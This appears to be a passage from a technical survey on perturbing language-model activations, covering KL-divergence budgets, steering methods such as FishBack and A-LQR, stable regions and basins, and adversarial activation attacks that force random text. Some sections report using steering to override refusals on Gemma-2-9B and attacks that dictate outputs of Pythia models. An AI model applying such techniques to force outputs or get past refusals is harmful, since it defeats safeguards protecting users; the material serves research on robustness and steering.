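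A particular token's probability can change considerably even when the KL divergence is small, because the gap between two logits changes in proportion to ε rather than ε². In the example, a perturbation of norm 0.1 at the inner layer can narrow the gap between A and B from 2 to 1.74 while the divergence stays below 0.006. Mudarisov and colleagues found the same pattern for the loss on the actual next token. A linear formula predicted changes in that loss almost as well as linear and quadratic terms together, and much better than the quadratic term alone.

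The budget for a tie from the last layer has a counterpart here. To first order, the smallest perturbation at layer ℓ that brings token i level with the leader j has norm

(z_j − z_i) / ‖Jᵀ(w_i − w_j)‖

In the example this is 2/2.6 = 0.77, compared with 0.71 at the last layer. Promoting B takes a larger perturbation at the inner layer because J shrinks the coordinate that B depends on, even though a smaller one is enough there to cause a given KL divergence.

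### Two optimal directions

Suppose we want to raise a score β·h that is linear in the final state h, such as the logit of "runs" minus the logit of "run". Its gradient with respect to the state at layer ℓ is q = Jᵀβ, so a perturbation δ at that layer raises the score by about q·δ. The best δ depends on which quantity we want to keep small.

If we measure a perturbation by its norm, the best direction is δ ∝ q, because by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality no other vector of the same length raises the score as much. Changing the score by ρ then requires a perturbation of norm ρ/‖q‖.

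A developer may care more about leaving the rest of the prediction alone. The problem is then to minimise ½δᵀGδ subject to q·δ = ρ. At the minimum, the gradient of the cost must be parallel to that of the constraint, so Gδ = νq for some number ν. Solving for δ and choosing ν to meet the constraint gives

δ = ρ G†q / (qᵀG†q)

Here G† is the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse if G has no zero eigenvalues. If G has zero eigenvalues, the formula requires q to have no component along their eigenvectors. The formula divides the component of q along each eigenvector of G by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the step gives extra weight to directions that hardly affect the prediction.

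The example shows how much budget this requires. Let the score be the logit of B minus the logit of A, and let ρ = 1.

| Direction | Norm needed | KL by the formula | True KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ ∝ q | 0.38 | 0.080 | 0.091 |
| δ ∝ G†q | 0.80 | 0.047 | 0.057 |

The second direction changes the prediction about 40% less than the first but requires twice the norm, so an adversary under a tight cap on ‖δ‖ would choose the first.

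### FishBack's test of the second direction

Wang and colleagues built a steering method, FishBack, on the formula for G†q. They tested it on three changes of verb form, from "run" to "runs", "running" and "ran". The test contexts were passages of web text where the model's three most probable next tokens were all verb forms from the test set, with a combined probability of at least 0.7. For each change, they used 50 contexts for GPT-2 Small and Llama-3-8B and 100 for Qwen3-8B, and perturbed each context at several layers.

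Every method had to raise the target form's share of the two forms' combined probability to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The measure of side effects was the off-target KL divergence, computed over all tokens outside the verb pairs after rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1. The formula minimises the total KL divergence, not just the off-target part. Wang and colleagues prove that the two goals coincide when the log-odds between the two forms are the same for every verb pair.

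The table compares FishBack with five existing methods. CAA adds an ordinary steering vector, and ActAdd adds the difference between the activations for a single pair of prompts. ITI finds its directions with probes on attention heads, ReFT learns its edit by training, and Representation Surgery fits an affine map. The last row shows the same procedure as FishBack with steps along q alone. Each entry is the median over cases of the other method's off-target divergence divided by FishBack's, with the share of cases that FishBack won in brackets. The table covers only early and middle layers for the two larger models.

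| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.42 (69%) | 2.22 (69%) | 1.77 (71%) |
| ActAdd | 6.52 (94%) | 3.50 (85%) | 2.93 (85%) |
| ITI | 2.01 (80%) | 3.08 (78%) | 3.61 (88%) |
| ReFT | 2.67 (87%) | 2.20 (71%) | 1.93 (70%) |
| Representation Surgery | 1.97 (81%) | 2.75 (77%) | 2.11 (75%) |
| Steps along q | 1.30 (80%) | 1.79 (70%) | 2.45 (87%) |

FishBack reduced off-target divergence by a median factor of 1.4 to 6.5 compared with the existing methods on GPT-2 Small, and by 1.8 to 3.6 on the two 8B models. The last row is the best evidence that G itself helps, because everything else stayed the same.

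The comparisons count only cases where both methods reached the target. ActAdd reached 13% of targets at layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, so its figure for that model excludes the many targets it missed at that layer. On Qwen3-8B, FishBack reached only 68–75% of targets, though no other method reached more than 59%. About three-quarters of the way through the layers of the 8B models, FishBack's advantage nearly vanished. After correction for multiple testing, 1 of 18 comparisons was significant on Llama-3-8B and 2 of 18 on Qwen3-8B.

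FishBack doesn't step exactly along G†q, because that direction can be so nearly perpendicular to q that reaching the target would take impractically large steps. At layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, its median cosine with q was 0.13, so a step along it needs almost eight times the minimum norm for the same change in score. Wang and colleagues fix the cosine at 0.3 on GPT-2 Small and 0.5 on the 8B models, and use G†q only to choose the part of the step perpendicular to q. Each step then has 3.3 times the minimum norm on GPT-2 Small and twice the minimum on the 8B models. On the 8B models, G†q already had a median cosine of 0.68 to 0.87 with q, so fixing the cosine at 0.5 turned the steps further from q than the direction given by the theory.

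The Jacobian seems essential. Replacing G with H, which ignores the layers in between, made off-target divergence 1.35 to 2.7 times as high on GPT-2 Small and 1.4 to 3.6 times as high on Qwen3-8B. Too few cases qualified on Llama-3-8B to draw a conclusion.

The gain in other settings is less clear. In the quadratic approximation, a step along q produces at most (c + 1)²/(4c) times the minimum divergence, where c is the condition number of G. For GPT-2 Small, c is around 5 × 10⁷ or higher, so this bound is above ten million, but the measured median gain was 1.3. Wang and colleagues argue that testing more concepts could not change the result that G†q is optimal. That is true within the approximation, but the size of the gain depends on how q lies relative to the eigenvectors of G, and we can infer little about that for a trait such as honesty from tests on three verb endings.

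### Perturbations at several layers

With access to several layers, an attacker or developer can divide the budget between them. Let x_k be the deviation from the unperturbed activation at layer k, A_k the Jacobian of that layer, and u_k the vector added after it. To first order,

x_{k+1} = A_k x_k + u_k

Each u_k then passes through all the layers above it. Write Φ_k for the product of their Jacobians. The deviation at the end is the sum of all the Φ_k u_k, and the controllability Gramian collects their effects in one matrix:

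M = Σ_k Φ_k Φ_kᵀ

The perturbations that produce a given final deviation x with the least total energy, meaning the smallest sum of squared norms, are u_k = Φ_kᵀ M⁻¹ x at each layer k. They produce x because Σ_k Φ_k Φ_kᵀ M⁻¹ x = x, and their total energy is xᵀM⁻¹x. The deviations reachable with total energy E² therefore form an ellipsoid whose semi-axes are E times the square roots of the eigenvalues of M. *Linear Dynamics & Control of Brain Networks* (Kim and Bassett, 2019) derives the corresponding formulas in continuous time, as a tool for planning brain stimulation.

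Take two places to add a vector, with one layer between them:

x₂ = A u₀ + u₁, with A = diag(1.2, 0.5)

The Gramian is AAᵀ + I = diag(2.44, 1.25). At total energy 1, the reach is √2.44 = 1.56 along the first axis and √1.25 = 1.12 along the second. Putting all the energy into u₀ would give a reach of 1.2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second, and putting it all into u₁ would give 1 along both. To reach 1.56 along the first axis, u₀ must have norm 0.77 and u₁ norm 0.64. The layer shrinks perturbations along the second axis, so the best split there has norm 0.45 for u₀ and 0.89 for u₁.

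If each layer has its own cap instead, both vectors can be as large as the cap. With a cap of 1 on each layer, the reach is 2.2 and 1.5. The total energy is then 2, and for that energy the Gramian gives a maximum reach of 2.21 and 1.58.

For the KL divergence, λ_max(HM) replaces λ_max(G). In the four-token example, adding vectors at these two places with a total norm of 0.1 produces a divergence of at most about 0.010, roughly twice the maximum for either place alone.

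Kim and Bassett also give an example of an uncontrollable system, in which the input acts on one of two units and the other unit does not respond to it. This linear model is controllable if the perturbation can change every coordinate just before the output, because M then includes the identity matrix. Every final deviation is then reachable with a large enough perturbation, and the Gramian determines how large it must be.

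### Using the linear model to steer

Skifstad and colleagues use the same layer-by-layer model in their steering method, A-LQR, but they choose the added vectors with a classical technique, the linear quadratic regulator. At each layer, the direction v_k is the usual steering vector for the trait, scaled to length 1. The target reading on this direction, β_k*, is a chosen multiple of the steering vector's original length. They compute the Jacobians A_k once, at the average activations for the desired trait.

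The regulator minimises a sum of penalties over all layers, Σ_k (x_kᵀQ_k x_k + u_kᵀR_k u_k). Here x_k is the deviation from the target, and the matrices Q_k and R_k set the price of missing the target and of intervening. The solution starts at the last layer and works backwards, so the vector at each layer takes into account what the later layers will do to it. The result is a fixed matrix K_k for each layer, and while the model writes, the method adds

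u_k = (β_k* − v_k·z_k) K_k v_k

where z_k is the current activation at the last token. The size of the step follows the current error, while its direction K_k v_k never changes. This works only if the Jacobians stay similar from text to text, which is why the similarity scores for Gemma-2-2B matter.

Skifstad and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the activations can deviate from their planned path. The bound adds up the initial deviation and the errors of the linear approximation, each multiplied by how much the later layers can amplify it under feedback. In ten runs on Gemma-2-2B, the actual deviation stayed within the bound at every layer. However, they estimated the constant for the linearisation error from sampled runs, so the test shows that the bound is plausible but doesn't guarantee that it holds for other texts.

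In a test on 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, A-LQR reduced the share of toxic continuations from 5.14% to 0.12% on Llama-3-8B, from 4.16% to 0.18% on Gemma-2-2B and from 3.26% to 0.12% on Qwen-2.5-14B. Skifstad and colleagues also tested a simpler feedback rule with the same targets but no Jacobians, and the comparison indicates how much the linear model contributes. The simpler rule left 0.66%, 0.80% and 0.60% of continuations toxic, respectively.

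The evidence for the linear model is mixed on questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. Qwen-2.5-14B's score rose from 53 to 76 with A-LQR and to 61 with the simpler rule. Llama-3-8B's score rose from 46.2 to nearly the same level with both methods, 63.6 with A-LQR and 63.0 with the simpler rule. A-LQR also had drawbacks. For example, Qwen-2.5-14B's score on a general knowledge test fell from 79% to 72% in the truthfulness setting.

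Perturbing only the last token limited the method's ability to override refusals. On Gemma-2-9B, the standard last-token version elicited harmful answers to 14% of 104 prompts. Its outputs contained no refusals, but most did not address the request. Applying the same rule at every token position raised the success rate to 77%. None of these results has a cap on ‖u_k‖, so we cannot infer from them what a given ε can achieve.

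### When the approximation can be trusted

The formula KL ≈ ½δᵀGδ omits the curvature of the layers between the perturbation and the output, and the change in H as the prediction moves. In the four-token example, the perturbation is at the last layer, so only the change in H causes error. The perturbation that makes A and B tie produces a true divergence of 0.280, while the formula gives 0.215. For a perturbation a tenth as long, the true divergence is 0.00221 and the formula gives 0.00215.

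Wang and colleagues derive a radius within which the error is under control. Suppose the neglected terms are at most C‖δ‖³, and let m be the smallest eigenvalue of G among the directions in use. The quadratic term is then at least ½m‖δ‖². The neglected terms are therefore at most a fraction η of it whenever

‖δ‖ ≤ ηm / 2C

This is a very cautious limit, because m can be millions of times smaller than the eigenvalues that matter for the prediction.

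A test of 900 cases went beyond this radius, using synthetic softmax models small enough to compute the exact best direction. The median step was 82 to 1,183 times longer than the radius, depending on the size of the model, but the median cosine between the formula's direction and the exact one was still at least 0.997. The formula can therefore pick a good direction at step sizes where its KL value is not guaranteed. However, these were not language models, and the target change in score was small (ρ = 0.1).

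FishBack takes up to 30 steps per case. On the 8B models, Wang and colleagues computed the Jacobian J only once, at the starting point. Recomputing it at every step took about 30 times as long and gave less accurate results, which they attribute to errors in the repeated estimates. These results are indirect evidence that, at least for these verb endings, the Jacobian changed little enough along the way that the initial one still worked.

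Mudarisov and colleagues tested the KL formula on real models. For random perturbations, it predicted the divergence well only at moderate sizes, because the effect of very small ones is lost in numerical noise. Perturbations along the leading eigenvectors of G, the directions the estimate ½ε²λ_max(G) concerns, have a much stronger effect. For these, the rank correlation between predicted and actual divergence was highest for the smallest perturbations and generally fell as they grew. However, a rank correlation shows only that larger predictions go with larger divergences, so the predicted values could still be off by a constant factor.

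To check a particular δ, we can run the model with the perturbation and measure the divergence. This doesn't rule out a larger divergence from another perturbation of the same norm. Away from the starting point, the response can plateau or change suddenly in ways that can't be predicted from J and H at the starting point.

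## Do real models respond smoothly as the perturbation grows?

Real models often don't respond smoothly. As a perturbation at an early layer grows in a fixed direction, the output typically changes little at first, then changes a lot over a small further increase in the perturbation's size.

### Stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found this pattern by blending the activations of two prompts. In one pair, the first prompt ended in "the street was very" and the second in "the street was in". Call their activations after the first layer, at the last position, A and B. The experiment runs the first prompt but substitutes

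A + α(B − A)

for A, with 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measures how far the activation after the last layer moves. The perturbation has norm α‖B − A‖, so α acts as a budget along one direction.

As the perturbation to Qwen2-0.5B grew, the output stayed almost constant, jumped, and then stayed almost constant again, whereas a linear model's output would have changed in proportion to the perturbation. Janiak and colleagues call the flat stretches stable regions. For two prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the response was nearly a straight line, which they interpret as a sign that both activations lie in the same region.

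Janiak and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on five OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Untrained models gave nearly straight lines. The jump became steeper with more training and in larger models. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. When they blended activations after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B instead of layer 1, the curve was smoother but still had a clear jump.

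Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced the flat stretches, or plateaus, to the MLPs of GPT-2 Large. Fixing the MLP outputs at their average over the blend removed the plateaus, while fixing the attention outputs changed little. Plateaus were flatter and jumps sharper when more layers lay between the perturbation and the measurement. The norm of the MLPs' Jacobians spiked at the jump. A Jacobian computed at the starting point therefore describes the plateau but does not predict the jump.

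Plateaus are not perfectly flat. *Chaos in reason* (2026) applied small perturbations around a single token and found that the change in later layers grew almost exactly in proportion to the size of the perturbation, with a fitted exponent of 0.993 ± 0.007. For the smallest perturbations, rounding in 16-bit arithmetic hid the effect. So the linear approximation can be accurate within a plateau.

### How far away is the edge?

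Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, rotated activations of GPT-2 small near the bottom of the network while keeping their norm constant. The KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40° for activations from real text, but rose immediately for random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations. A rotation by θ moves an activation by 2 sin(θ/2) times its norm, so 40° corresponds to a relative budget of 0.68.

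This result is for random directions that follow the covariance of real activations. Directions drawn uniformly had much less effect. Heimersheim and Mendel also found that the plateau ended sooner in directions towards other real activations. Heimersheim became less confident in that comparison after *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced a better random baseline, which might explain much of the difference.

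Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured where plateaus end in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, including Gemma-2-9B. They rotated the last token's activation at layer 2 and recorded how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved, taking the median over 30 short web texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this distance exceeds a threshold.

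The most responsive directions had up to about 70 times the effect of the least responsive, measured by KL divergence. No single threshold worked for all of them, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim set one for each pair of directions, at half the smaller of the two maximum responses. Angles from different pairs are therefore not directly comparable.

Within each pair, they compared the two directions with mixtures of both. Let the plateau break at angle α₁ along the first direction and α₂ along the second. They fitted the breaking angle α of a mixture with weights cos φ and sin φ by

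(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

The quadratic formula ½δᵀGδ corresponds to p = 2, because its level curves are ellipses. If p is larger than 2, mixtures have to go further than they would on an ellipse.

| Directions | How they are obtained | Median p |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | average difference between matched prompts, such as "he" and "she" | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder | learned by a network that splits activations into a few active features | 2.19 |
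| MELBO | optimised to change a later layer as much as possible | 2.16 |
| Random differences | average difference between unrelated texts | 2.02 |
| Random | drawn uniformly | 2.02 |
| Principal components | directions in which activations vary most | 1.97 |

The deviation from 2 is consistent but small. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture needs a sin α about 5% larger at p = 2.3 than at p = 2. Contrastive directions also had mean exponents above 2 in all six models and at layers 5, 10 and 20.

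Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret this as error correction. If a network stores more features than it has dimensions, the features interfere with one another, and the network has to suppress this noise while still responding to real features. They acknowledge other explanations, such as general robustness acquired in training, or layers that return unusual activations to the region where real ones lie.

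### Basins

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, rotated an activation through a full circle of constant norm and passed every point through several layers. They measured the speed at which the output moves as the input rotates. Where the speed is low, the layers draw neighbouring points together relative to the surrounding space. In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, real activations lie in low-speed zones called basins. When the rotation is in a random direction, the speed peaks about 90° from the real activation on either side.

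A high-speed barrier separates two real activations on a circle through them, whereas two artificial activations with realistic mean and covariance usually share a basin. The height of the barrier distinguished real from artificial pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model and the type of artificial activation. AUROC is the probability that a random case from one group scores higher than a random case from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) had already found that activations assembled from sparse autoencoder features lack the plateaus of real ones.

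The evidence for error correction is less direct. Real activations generally grow in norm from layer to layer, while artificial ones shrink at many layers. After several more layers, the artificial ones grow at nearly the normal rate. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as the model having moved them to a more natural region. But an activation's norm can return to normal growth without the activation recovering its original meaning.

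If basins matter for behaviour, steering should work best when it moves an activation into the basin for the intended behaviour. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving only the activation at the first token of the answer into a "refusal" basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

Finlayson and colleagues ran a larger test on switching Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese. They added the difference between the average Chinese and English activations at layer 16, at varying strengths. For each source, the table gives the share of 10,000 English contexts in which the most probable next token became Chinese.

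| Choice of strength | Wikipedia | Other web text |
|---|---|---|
| the plain difference vector | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| one tuned strength for all contexts | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| lowest speed in the neighbouring basin, per context | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| best strength in hindsight, per context | 79.1% | 82.4% |

Using the basins to choose the strength beat the tuned strength by 1 and 3 percentage points. The comparison included no other rule that adapts the strength to each context, so some of the gain may come from adapting the strength rather than from using the basins to do it. Some strength along this single direction makes a Chinese token most probable in at least 79% of the Wikipedia contexts (last row). In about 4%, the top token remained non-Chinese even at the best strength, mainly when the model was completing a partial word.

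### How probabilities change with steering strength

Even without plateaus, softmax alone can turn a steady shift in the logits into an abrupt change in probability. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* derives how this happens when a vector v is added with strength α.

The theory treats the model as an output matrix applied to one freely chosen activation per context, with no further layers and no normalisation. The vocabulary is divided into separate concepts, such as lower-case and upper-case letters, and each context contains only one concept. A token's probability depends only on whether its concept matches the context's, and is higher when it does. The model has learned these probabilities exactly. The vector v is an ordinary steering vector, computed from contexts with and without the target concept.

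Let M(z) be the average log-probability of token z over the contexts with the concept minus its average over those without it. Logits equal log-probabilities up to a constant shared by all tokens, so adding αv raises the logit of z by αM(z), plus another shared constant. Hence

p_α(z) ∝ p₀(z) · exp(α M(z))

The logarithm of p_α(z) grows at the rate M(z) − M̄, where M̄ is the average of M weighted by the current probabilities. As α increases, probability moves to tokens with higher M, so M̄ rises. Each token becomes more probable until M̄ exceeds its M(z), and then becomes less probable.

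For example, suppose "joyful" has M = 2 and a probability of 1%, "happy" has M = 1 and a probability of 10%, and all other tokens have M = 0 and a combined probability of 89%.

| α | "joyful" | "happy" | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 89% |
| 1 | 6% | 22% | 72% |
| 2.24 | 33% | 35% | 33% |
| 4 | 82% | 15% | 2% |

"Happy" peaks at α = 2.24 and then loses probability to "joyful", which keeps rising because it has the highest M. Tokens of the target concept always have a positive M, and other tokens have an M of zero or less. Off-target tokens therefore peak earlier, often at a negative α, in which case they lose probability as soon as α rises above zero. The total probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve.

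The theory also predicts that the cross-entropy, the average loss on the correct next token, rises in proportion to α² when α is near zero. The coefficient is half the variance of M, averaged over contexts, as in the KL formula for small logit shifts.

Experiments on eleven models, from a one-layer network to models with 8 billion parameters, matched much of the theory. With twelve target concepts, most of the tokens favoured at high strength rose and fell as predicted, while a few kept rising. The loss was U-shaped around zero. The S-shaped curve for the target concept was less reliable, and the paper calls it "more often true than false" across its additional tests. Steering at early layers fitted worst, because the tokens that rose were less often related to the concept. The tokens that dominated at high strength generally had the most extreme M only when the vector was added at the final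 layer. This is unsurprising because the theory leaves out the layers between the added vector and the output.

Some mismatches came from the measurement. When Gemma 3 1B was steered towards "evil", the measured share of evil texts rose, dipped and rose again. The language model that judged the texts had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, and stricter instructions removed most of the early rise.

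For real transformers, the paper proves that if the vector is nonzero at every position, the logits approach those produced by the normalised vector alone as α grows, whatever the prompt. Along a fixed direction, increasing an already very large budget therefore makes almost no new outputs reachable, and prompts with different initial predictions end up with the same one.

Whole answers can also change abruptly. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found that weak steering had hardly any effect, while strong steering produced nonsense. Near the threshold between the two, most answers were either on topic or completely derailed. The threshold varied significantly between steering directions.

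### Do margins predict which outputs will change?

The leading token should be easier to displace when its margin is small. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which played all five members of a committee debating health policy. With greedy decoding, the unperturbed debate repeated exactly. They perturbed the activation at layer 27, near the top of the network, while the model generated one token, and checked whether any of the next ten tokens changed. The perturbations ranged in relative size from 0 to 1, and their directions included random ones and differences between prompt versions.

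The text changed in 604 of 5,120 trials (11.8%) at low-margin positions and in none of the 2,560 trials at high-margin positions. The low-margin total includes 640 trials with no perturbation. At low-margin positions, the text changed in 52% of trials when the perturbation was as long as the activation (ε = 1), 20% at ε = 0.3, and about 4% on average for sizes from 0.001 to 0.1.

The trials came from only five points in one debate, so they are far from independent. However, the contrast also appeared in five other policy scenarios, with changes in 542 of 3,640 low-margin trials and 3 of 1,820 high-margin ones. In a smaller test with a 3-billion-parameter model, changes occurred in 53 of 308 low-margin trials and none of the 154 high-margin ones.

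The direction of the perturbation also mattered. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai computed the gradient of the margin and perturbed the activation in both directions along it. The text changed in 43.3% of trials when the perturbation reduced the margin and in 2.5% when it increased the margin. For perturbations close to the output, the gradient at the starting point therefore helps predict whether the text will change.

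The first-order estimate was much less reliable at the middle layer of Qwen3-32B. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 399 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly and six rewordings of each. Of the 2,394 rewordings, 193 led to a wrong answer. For each one, they measured the shift δ that it caused in the middle-layer activation at the last prompt token. If m is the original margin over a wrong option and g is its gradient, the first-order estimate of the new margin is m + g·δ. By this estimate, the answer should change when −g·δ/m exceeds 1 for any wrong option.

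| Predictor of a wrong answer | AUROC |
|---|---|
| first-order estimate, −g·δ/m | 0.683 |
| original margin alone | 0.869 |
| original margin, size of the shift, and its growth from the middle to the final layer | 0.907 |

The first-order estimate was worse than ignoring the shift, and its ratio almost never exceeded 1. The third predictor did best, but it requires running the reworded prompt to measure how much the shift grows.

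Curvature may not be the only cause of this failure. Rewording a question changes activations at many positions, but the estimate uses only one, so Hu and colleagues reject this particular estimate but not gradients in general. In another test, they inserted a shift directly into the activations. Following the gradient along the whole path described the effect better than using only the gradient at the start, as we would expect if the response is curved. The gap between the effect of the inserted shift and that of the full rewording was even larger.

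First-order estimates work well once the change in the logits is known. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined how often compressing a model's weights changes its most probable token. A first-order calculation with no fitted parameters came close to the measured rate, with median ratios of measured to predicted changes between 0.93 and 1.09 across text collections. Predicting how the layers alter a perturbation before it reaches the logits is harder.

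### How the reachable set grows

Plateaus can make the first-order budget for a new leading token badly wrong. As a toy example, suppose that a perturbation of norm s in the best direction changes the current token's lead to

2 − 4 / (1 + exp(−10(s − 0.5)))

The lead is 1.97 without a perturbation and reaches zero at s = 0.5. But it initially falls by only 0.27 per unit of s, so the linear estimate puts the tie at a budget of 7.4, about fifteen times too high. The linear estimate will instead be too low if the activation starts on a steep stretch just before a plateau.

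The reachable set can grow quickly even when the response in one direction is flat. The directions that leave the plateau first determine when the set expands, and a random direction is unlikely to be among them. In Shimao and Khern-am-nuai's main test, the perturbations that changed the text had a median cosine of 0.0138 with the direction that reduces the margin fastest. To first order, a perturbation in that direction could achieve the same reduction with about one-seventieth of the norm.

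The 0 of 2,560 result for high-margin positions is therefore compatible with a large reachable set. Some of those perturbations were as long as the activation, and a perturbation of that length would cancel the activation entirely if it pointed in the opposite direction. Finding the smallest budget for a given output requires searching over directions at several budgets, because a direction that has almost no effect at one budget may produce that output at a slightly larger one.

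## How many output tokens can one perturbation dictate?

In the best cases measured, one perturbed activation can dictate over a hundred random tokens, and one trained input vector can make an 8-billion-parameter model output more than a thousand tokens of a book. These experiments limit how many positions and coordinates may change, but not the norm of the change.

### A ceiling from counting

Under greedy decoding, the context and the perturbation together determine the whole continuation. There can't be more reachable continuations than there are different perturbations, and a vector of d coordinates with p bits each has at most 2^(dp) possible values. Picking out one string of T tokens from a vocabulary of V takes T·log₂V bits. If a single vector is to be able to select any such string, then

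T ≤ dp / log₂V

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a vector with 2,048 coordinates of 16 bits each. Those 32,768 bits can specify at most about 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. This limit applies to arbitrary strings, because text that the model would write anyway needs no perturbation, however long it is.

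A norm budget ε lowers the ceiling further. Suppose each reachable continuation has a perturbation within the budget around which every vector up to a distance of r/2 gives the same continuation. Then r is the smallest useful step. The balls of radius r/2 for different continuations cannot overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius ε + r/2. Volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so there are at most (1 + 2ε/r)^d such balls, which amounts to

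d·log₂(1 + 2ε/r) bits

For d = 2,048 and a vocabulary of 50,304, this gives:

| ε/r | Bits per coordinate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 208 |
| 10 | 4.39 | 576 |
| 100 | 7.65 | 1,003 |

Once ε is much larger than r, a tenfold increase in ε adds only about 3.3 bits per coordinate. The step r is not zero in practice. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, trained vectors that make GPT-2 write a chosen sentence, and found that vectors within some radius of each one produced the same sentence. Both formulas give only upper bounds, because a network may map many different vectors to the same text.

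### Forcing random text

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much of this ceiling real models reach. The model receives a context of random tokens, and the attack adds a perturbation to the activations of the first a tokens, just after the embedding layer. In most runs, these a tokens are the whole context. The target continuation is a string of t random tokens.

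To find the perturbation, Fort computes the loss on each target token, given the perturbed context and the correct target tokens before it. He averages these losses and uses the gradient to update the perturbation for up to 300 steps. An attack succeeds if greedy decoding then produces the target. He repeats this with new contexts and targets to get a success rate for each target length t. t_max is the length at which a curve fitted to these rates falls to 50%.

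Two variations make the task harder. In one, the perturbation may use only a random fraction f of the coordinates. In the other, the same perturbation has to force n different targets in n different contexts. The results follow a simple law:

t_max = κ·f·a/n

The constant κ is the number of tokens that one fully controlled position can dictate. The counting argument suggests this law, since n targets take n times as many bits to specify and a fraction f of the coordinates supplies only a fraction f of the bits. On Pythia-1.4B, Fort tried twelve combinations, with up to eight positions, up to eight simultaneous targets and as few as one-eighth of the coordinates. All twelve results lay close to the same line, which reaches about 1,000 tokens at eight positions.

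Fort then compares the bits that the attacker controls with the bits that the target specifies. He calls the ratio the attack resistance:

χ = dp / (κ·log₂V)

The resistance χ would be 1 if every bit of the perturbation could determine one bit of the output. An activation in Pythia-1.4B has d = 2,048 coordinates of p = 16 bits each, so it holds 32,768 bits. Each token from the model's vocabulary of 50,304 takes 15.6 bits to specify, and the attacker can dictate κ ≈ 128 tokens, or about 2,005 bits of output. χ is therefore 32,768/2,005, or about 16, which means that each 16-bit coordinate determines about one bit of text.

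| Model | Parameters | d | κ (tokens) | Counting limit (tokens) | χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 33M | 768 | 27 | 787 | 29 |
| Pythia | 70M | 512 | 24 | 525 | 22 |
| Pythia | 160M | 768 | 36 | 787 | 22 |
| Pythia | 410M | 1,024 | 70 | 1,049 | 15 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3B | 2,048 | 43 | 2,099 | 49 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3B | 2,048 | 78 | 2,099 | 27 |
| Pythia | 1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 2,098 | 16 |
| Pythia | 2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 2,623 | 25 |

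The Pythia models fit Fort's description of χ as remarkably constant, between about 16 and 25, but Phi-1 has a χ of 49. κ differs threefold among the three models with d = 2,048, so the width of an activation only roughly predicts how much text it can dictate. Training must also matter, and the optimiser may too, since 300 steps might not find the best perturbation.

It is also unclear what the 50% at t_max measures. Fort describes it in the text as the share of attacks that succeed, but in the captions of his curves as the fraction of target tokens predicted correctly. If the captions are right, half the tokens in a target of length t_max are wrong, and an attacker can dictate less error-free text than κ suggests.

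### Distance, and replacing tokens instead

A perturbation can affect tokens much later in the context. Fort tested this in Pythia-70M by placing random tokens between the perturbed position and the target. κ did not fall with up to about 100 tokens in between. Beyond that, it declined with the logarithm of the distance, but one position still dictated about 8 tokens at a distance of 2,000 tokens, nearly the whole context window.

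The decline may be specific to that small model or to the random filler. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, trained an input vector to make SmolLM2-1.7B reproduce a passage from a book, with up to 1,024 tokens of the same book between the vector and the passage. The vector dictated 335 tokens on average when the passage followed immediately, and 353 to 364 at every longer distance they tried.

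Fort also ran the attack with ordinary tokens. On Pythia-70M, he replaced the first tokens of a 40-token context one at a time, trying the whole vocabulary at each position and keeping the best one. Reaching a 50% success rate took about 12 replacements for one target token, 17 for two and 33 for four. One replaced token therefore dictates about 0.12 output tokens, while one perturbed activation dictates 24, about 200 times as many.

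Per bit of input, however, the token attack controls more output. It needs about 8 bits of input for each bit of output, compared with 22 for the activation attack. A better search could only lower the figure for tokens, because the greedy search misses tokens that work only in combination. Fort concludes that the activation attack is strong because it controls many more bits.

### One trained input vector

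Kuratov and colleagues test how much text a single vector can hold. They place one trainable vector before the text, where a token embedding would go, and optimise it for up to 5,000 steps so that the model predicts the text that follows. This amounts to an unlimited perturbation of one embedding. They count a length as recovered if the model predicts at least 99% of the tokens correctly.

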